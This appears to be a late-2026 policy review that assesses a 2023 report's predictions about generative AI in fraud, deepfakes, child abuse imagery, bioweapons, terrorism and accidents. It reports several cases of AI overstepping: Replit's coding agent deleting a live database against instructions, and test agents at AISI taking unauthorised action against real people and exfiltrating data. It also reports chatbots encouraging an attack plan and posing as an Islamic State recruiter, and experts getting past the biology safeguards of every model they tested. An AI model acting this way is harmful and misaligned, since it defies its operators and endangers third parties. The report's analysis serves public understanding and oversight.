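Heiding and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent emails to 101 people who had agreed to take part in a study. When an AI system researched the recipients and wrote the emails, 54% clicked the link. Emails from human experts also achieved 54%, while generic phishing emails achieved 12%. The sample was small, and people who click a link don't necessarily lose money, but this is good evidence that AI can match expert quality at much lower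 cost.

National figures are harder to interpret:

| Source | Period | Finding | Does it isolate AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office for National Statistics | Year to March 2025 | 4.2 million frauds against people in England and Wales, up 31% | No |
| FBI | 2025 | About a million complaints of internet crime; losses of nearly $21 billion, up from $16.6 billion | Yes: about 22,000 complaints and $893 million |
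| US Federal Trade Commission | 2024 | Losses of $12.5 billion, up 25% | No |

The FBI's AI category covers roughly 2% of complaints and 4% of losses. The true share is probably higher, because victims usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote a message. The number of fraud reports to the Federal Trade Commission barely changed in 2024, but the share that involved a loss rose from 27% to 38%. More convincing scams could explain the increase, but so could a shift towards more lucrative scams such as fake investments.

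In Britain, however, the number of scams in which a criminal persuades someone to make a payment fell by 20% in 2024, according to the banking trade body UK Finance. AI ought to help this kind of fraud most, but better checks by banks may have outweighed any help that criminals got from it. Fraud has grown overall, and criminals do use AI, but nobody has shown that AI caused most of the growth.

The report's prediction that AI agents "may soon" automate fraud has only partly come true. According to RUSI, OpenAI said in July 2026 that it had disrupted a Cambodia-based network that used ChatGPT in investment, romance and police-impersonation scams. Scam compounds in the region still rely on large numbers of workers, many of them trafficked, so AI there seems to be helping people commit fraud more than replacing them.

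### Voices and faces

The 2023 interviewees disagreed about whether voice cloning had passed a "threshold of believability". One considered voice cloning technically solved. Another said believability depends on the listener, since a cloned voice might fool a frightened relative but not someone examining the recording closely.

Cloned voices now often fool ordinary listeners. In *Voice Clones Sound Realistic but Not (Yet) Hyperrealistic*, Lavan and colleagues (2025) found that people judged cloned voices to be human 58% of the time and real voices 62% of the time. In *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that listeners took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time. Both experiments used short recordings and untrained listeners, so they do not show whether a clone would fool a close friend in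 a long conversation or pass a forensic examination. The sceptical interviewee's distinction therefore still stands.

The engineering company Arup lost about £20 million to a deepfake fraud in early 2024. An employee in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer, and suspected phishing. The employee then joined a video call with what appeared to be the officer and several colleagues, all of them fake, and was convinced enough to make 15 transfers. Hong Kong police believed that the criminals had prepared the footage in advance from existing videos. If so, they did not need to imitate anyone live. The case supports the report's claim that different kinds of fake media are more effective when combined. A familiar safeguard would still have worked if the employee had used it, which was to confirm the request by telephoning the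 officer on a known number.

The report recommended that industry and academia work together on ways to measure voice mimicry and its detection. In February 2026, two years after the Arup fraud, the Home Office announced a broader project with Microsoft and others to evaluate tools that detect all kinds of deepfakes.

### Child sexual abuse material

Janjeva and colleagues called AI-generated child sexual abuse material a high-risk growth area, and it has since grown sharply. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to find and remove such material online, confirmed 245 reports containing AI-generated material in 2024, up from 51 in 2023. Its analysts identified 3,440 AI-generated videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, and placed about 65% of them in the most severe category under UK law. The counts depend on what people report and where the analysts look, but changes in searching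 could hardly explain a rise of that size.

In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects reports from technology companies, received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025. The total is a poor measure of how much abuse material offenders have made with AI, because Bloomberg reported that the vast majority came from Amazon, which had found such material in data it had gathered to train AI.

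The main concern in the 2023 report was the effect of realistic synthetic images on investigations. Police prioritise children in immediate danger. If officers cannot tell whether an image is synthetic, they may spend weeks looking for a child who does not exist, or dismiss an image of a real child as artificial. Better detection would not remove the difficulty, because many images are partly real, and a synthetic image can still have an identifiable victim. In October 2024 a British court sentenced Hugh Nelson to 18 years in prison for offences that included using AI to turn ordinary photographs of real children into abuse images.

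UK law already banned child abuse images, including realistic synthetic ones, but it was unclear whether the law covered AI models built to produce them. An offender could share such a model without sharing a single image, and Janjeva and colleagues asked the Home Office to clarify the legal position. They compared the problem to that of digital designs for 3D-printed guns. The Australian state of New South Wales made it an offence to possess those designs in 2015.

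The government responded with the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which received Royal Assent in April 2026. The Act makes it an offence to possess, make or distribute an AI tool made or adapted to generate child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. It also allows authorised organisations to test whether models can produce such images. Developers could not safely do this before because the test itself might have been illegal. Ministers bring much of the Act into force in stages.

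The offence covers people who exchange these tools, but it depends on whether a tool was made or adapted for abuse, not on its training data. A general-purpose model does not meet that test merely because it was trained on abuse images, which can enter training data without the developer's knowledge. Days after the CETaS report appeared, the Stanford Internet Observatory announced that it had found more than 1,000 confirmed abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train popular image generators.

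## Has AI led to physical attacks, and has careless use been the greater danger?

Janjeva and colleagues expected generative AI to help unskilled attackers less with biological and chemical attacks than with fraud. They reasoned that a chatbot can produce a whole phishing email, which is only text, but a weapon also takes materials, equipment and manual skill.

### Advice and laboratory skill

"The Rapid Rise of Generative AI" acknowledged that a chatbot helps an attacker reach information that is public but hard to find. But it judged that an unskilled person would not know what to ask, could not tell whether the answers were right, and would lack the laboratory skill to handle pathogens. It expressed more concern about laboratories that let AI models control equipment over the internet, because a machine could then do some of the practical work.

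They also cited a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that led to the opposite conclusion. Students with no scientific training had an hour to find out whether chatbots could help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four possible pathogens, outlined how people might make them, and suggested suppliers unlikely to check orders. The researchers concluded that people without laboratory training would soon have access to such pathogens. But the students never entered a laboratory, so the exercise did not test whether a novice could act on the advice. It also had no comparison group doing the same task with a search engine.

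The advice has since become much better. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), experts with doctorates scored 38% on difficult biology questions, and the best models scored up to 60% higher than that. AISI also asked non-experts to write a laboratory plan for recovering a virus. Those with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan, compared with those who had only the internet. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%. Novices can evidently ask useful questions, though most of their answers were still wrong.

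In May 2025 Anthropic added stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar step in July, though it said it had no definitive evidence that its model could help a novice cause severe harm. AISI tested two leading systems released six months apart. Its experts got round the older system's biological safeguards in ten minutes but needed more than seven hours for the newer one's. However, they found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested, and users of open-weight models can remove the protections cheaply.

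### Novices in the laboratory

A randomised trial provides the most direct public evidence on laboratory skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. The participants had eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus. The tasks used a virus not known to cause disease. The researchers let 77 participants use leading AI models and the internet, while the other 76 could use only the internet. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to use. The models included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and OpenAI's o3, with GPT-5 available for the last two weeks. The filters that normally block dangerous answers were off.

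Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%) and tended to get further through the other tasks. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, which suggests that people learn laboratory technique better by watching than by reading.

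The trial could have missed a real effect of AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A large boost from the models of mid-2025 is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is quite possible.

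It is also unclear how much of the failure was due to a lack of laboratory skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In one task, participants had to choose the right components on a computer before starting the practical work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, of whom 12, or 21%, finished the task. But many of the 56 ordered several components and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right components and the right method, which raises the success rate at the practical stage to 41%.

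Those 29 may have been more able than the rest, so better advice would not necessarily have brought everyone up to 41%. Still, bad advice explains some of what looked like a lack of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models released in 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, so a new trial could find a larger effect.

AISI has reported that novices in its own studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks using an LLM, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. AISI gave no figures, and keener participants may have both asked the LLM more questions and worked harder at the tasks. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, heavier use of AI did not predict success at growing cells.

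Complete beginners may also not be the greatest concern. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than beginners do because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. This supports the CETaS reasoning about beginners but leaves a larger group that faces lower obstacles. The concern about automated laboratories has become more realistic. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed protein experiments that an automated laboratory then carried out. Professionals supervised the work, and its purpose was harmless.

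No biological or chemical attack is publicly known to have depended on generative AI. The CETaS judgment fits the evidence up to mid-2025 fairly well, but it is less certain to hold for the models of late 2026. Better evidence will be hard to get. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* notes that studies of AI and weapons development may be illegal, and that much of the relevant data is classified.

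Janjeva and colleagues recommended that the government include generative AI in its planned network for monitoring biological threats. The government's most concrete public step since then has been voluntary guidance, published in October 2024, asking companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their orders and customers. That guidance addresses a different obstacle to an attack, the purchase of materials.

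### Terrorism and the trusted contact

Janjeva and colleagues expected terrorists to use generative AI for propaganda sooner than for recruitment. They argued that radicalisation usually starts with a person the recruit trusts and requires empathy and humour, which AI models were not good at in 2023. Propaganda is easier because much of its audience already sympathises. The known examples were minor, such as posters from pro-al-Qaeda outlets and a far-right guide to making memes with AI. A participant in the CETaS workshop thought that jihadists would not entrust their message to a chatbot because they care about its authenticity, whereas the extreme right might not mind.

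The case of Jaswant Singh Chail does not fit this account neatly. On Christmas Day 2021 Chail, then 19, broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages, many of them romantic or sexual, with "Sarai", a chatbot companion he had created on the app Replika. When he told Sarai about his plan, its replies encouraged him. In October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years for offences including treason.

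No human recruited Chail, and he had the idea before he created the chatbot Sarai in December 2021. Earlier that year he had applied for military and police jobs in the hope of getting close to the royal family. He was also mentally ill. Sarai reinforced his intention, but nobody can know whether he would have gone ahead without the chatbot.

According to CREST, a 2024 paper on inflection points by Janjeva and colleagues considered how AI could affect radicalisation if it became more persuasive, more socially aware, and better at finding material and using it to tailor messages. The paper also considered whether extremists would be willing to use the technology. The technical changes have largely happened. Chatbots can shift political opinions in conversation, and looking up documents is now an ordinary feature. AISI reports that more than one in three UK citizens have used AI for company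 or emotional support. If recruitment needs a trusted contact, a chatbot could be that contact for some people, and the 2023 judgment gave this possibility too little weight.

Jonathan Hall, the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, tested chatbots himself and in January 2024 described one on Character.AI that posed as a leader of Islamic State and tried to recruit him. He pointed out that only humans can commit terrorism offences, so it is hard to hold anyone responsible for what a chatbot writes. In a July 2025 report, he recommended that the government consider a new offence covering programs designed to stir up hatred. However, no public case shows a chatbot recruiting someone who had no prior interest in violence.

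Since 2025, several attackers have used chatbots for planning. On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, an American soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck that exploded outside a Trump hotel in Las Vegas, injuring seven people. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. He probably gained little from it, since OpenAI said the answers contained information already public on the internet and he had served in the special forces. In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring others. Investigators said he had consulted an AI chat program, but they also accused another man of sending him chemicals, which may have helped him more than the chatbot's answers.

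In other cases, we know only that the attacker used a chatbot. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June over violent content and had decided not to tell the police. The ban raises a serious question about when companies should report users, but it does not show that ChatGPT encouraged or helped with the attack.

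So far, attackers seem to have used chatbots much as they would use a search engine. Janjeva and colleagues called terrorist use a "medium-to-long-term" risk, but attackers were consulting chatbots little more than a year later. The researchers also recommended that the Home Office and counter-terrorism police commission research on the stages of radicalisation at which AI might help. The research most needed now would compare attackers with the unknown number of people who discuss violence with a chatbot and never act on it.

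### Over-trust and accidents

Many interviewees thought accidents and misplaced trust were a greater threat than hostile states or lone attackers. The report's main example was the Post Office scandal. Over 14 years, prosecutors brought cases against more than 700 people who ran post offices, relying mainly on figures from the Horizon system. In July 2025 a public inquiry found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result. The report's AI example was the AI-generated mushroom guides sold on Amazon. Sellers presented them as the work of human writers, so buyers had no particular reason to doubt them.

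A similar British case came to light in January 2026. In autumn 2025, local officials had barred fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa on the advice of West Midlands Police, who cited an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs that the force did not use AI, then admitted that the false match had come from Microsoft's Copilot. He retired within days. Inspectors found that the force had favoured evidence supporting a ban, so the Copilot error was not the only cause. The error fitted what the police already believed, which made them less likely to check it.

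One CETaS interviewee predicted that hearing "just a couple of examples" of such failures would change how the public saw the police and the courts. Such failures have also occurred in court cases. In June 2025 the High Court in London considered a claim for about £89 million in which 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist. The claimant had used AI for research, and his solicitor had not checked the results.

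AI agents can do damage directly, without anyone believing a false statement. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database despite being told to change nothing. A more serious failure took place at AISI a year later. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, giving them internet access and switching off some safety filters. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the models came from Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

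AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes the tighter limits on internet access and the live monitoring that AISI put in place before resuming most of the work around the start of October. In 2023, Janjeva and colleagues had recommended that anyone running such agents keep a human involved, record the agents' actions and write down the worst they could do.

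### Comparing accidents with malice

The interviewees' claim is hard to test because nobody counts the two kinds of harm in the same way. Victims report fraud to the police, and charities search for abuse images. But a person harmed by an AI error in a benefits decision may never learn that AI was involved. The organisation responsible may not know either, or may keep quiet.

Accidents and attacks also differ in frequency and severity. If ten million people used AI at work and one in 1,000 made an error that cost £500, the errors would cost £5 million in total. The Arup fraud alone cost more than that, but ordinary errors would cost more than the fraud if the error rate were ten times higher. Nobody knows the true rate. Some harms involve both carelessness and attack. For example, a company may carelessly give an AI agent too much access, which a criminal may then exploit.

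On the public evidence to December 2026, deliberate misuse has done more measurable damage than careless use, especially through fraud and child abuse imagery. The documented accidents have mostly led to embarrassment, wasted money and bad decisions. But the public record can understate the harm from faulty systems, as it did with Horizon, where prosecutions continued for years before the courts accepted that the system was at fault. The interviewees may yet be right that careless use is the greater danger, particularly with agents, whose mistakes can spread before anyone notices.

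### High-stakes work and red lines

Janjeva and colleagues considered generative AI too unreliable for the highest-stakes security work but expected it to be useful to intelligence analysts as an assistant. They cited advice from GCHQ's chief data scientist to treat an LLM as an "extremely junior analyst" whose work needs checking. They also described an experiment in which Kenneth Payne, a professor who studies strategy, asked a model about a Russian invasion of Ukraine. The model, whose training data ended before the invasion, called an invasion "risky" and predicted resistance, which was close to expert opinion at the time. Such broad answers could hardly have been wrong, so the experiment provides little evidence about reliability.

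Models now have far more knowledge and can work for much longer without help. In June 2025 Anthropic announced models built for American national security agencies and said that some agencies had already deployed them. But high-stakes work also requires predictable behaviour. If a model that is right 99% of the time writes 1,000 intelligence summaries, about ten will be wrong, and an analyst who has come to trust it may not find them. The old claim that models are too inaccurate looks dated, but the argument for human supervision is still strong after the West Midlands and AISI cases.

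Agencies must also delete data collected under a warrant when the warrant expires, but the data's influence is hard to remove from a model trained on it. Better accuracy does not solve this legal problem. Janjeva and colleagues recommended research into "machine unlearning", which tries to remove that influence. Researchers have since found that a little further training can often restore what unlearning appeared to have removed.

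The report proposed red lines for the most dangerous uses, such as nuclear command, where governments largely agree. Britain, France and the United States committed in 2022 to human control over nuclear weapons, and the American and Chinese presidents endorsed the principle in November 2024. For public services, British guidance from January 2024 warned departments against letting generative AI alone make significant decisions, such as those about a person's health or safety. But the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the legal limits on fully automated decisions about people, though it kept their right to ask for human review.

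The closest public equivalent to the proposed register of models is a set of records in which departments describe the algorithmic tools they already use. These records help the public see what government is doing, but they do not help officials choose between models. AISI's trends report does not help them choose either, because AISI decided not to compare named models or developers.

The report had more success with its call for wider testing, or at least AISI's later work has moved in that direction. According to CREST, a 2023 review by Weidinger and colleagues found that 85.6% of existing evaluations covered what models could do and only 5.3% covered how people interacted with them. AISI now runs trials of how much models help novices, how far they persuade people and whether users become emotionally dependent on them. It has published less on what happens once a whole organisation relies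 on a model, which is where the West Midlands error arose. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that AISI still sees gaps in how developers and governments test models, and that it published technical guidance on them in October 2026.
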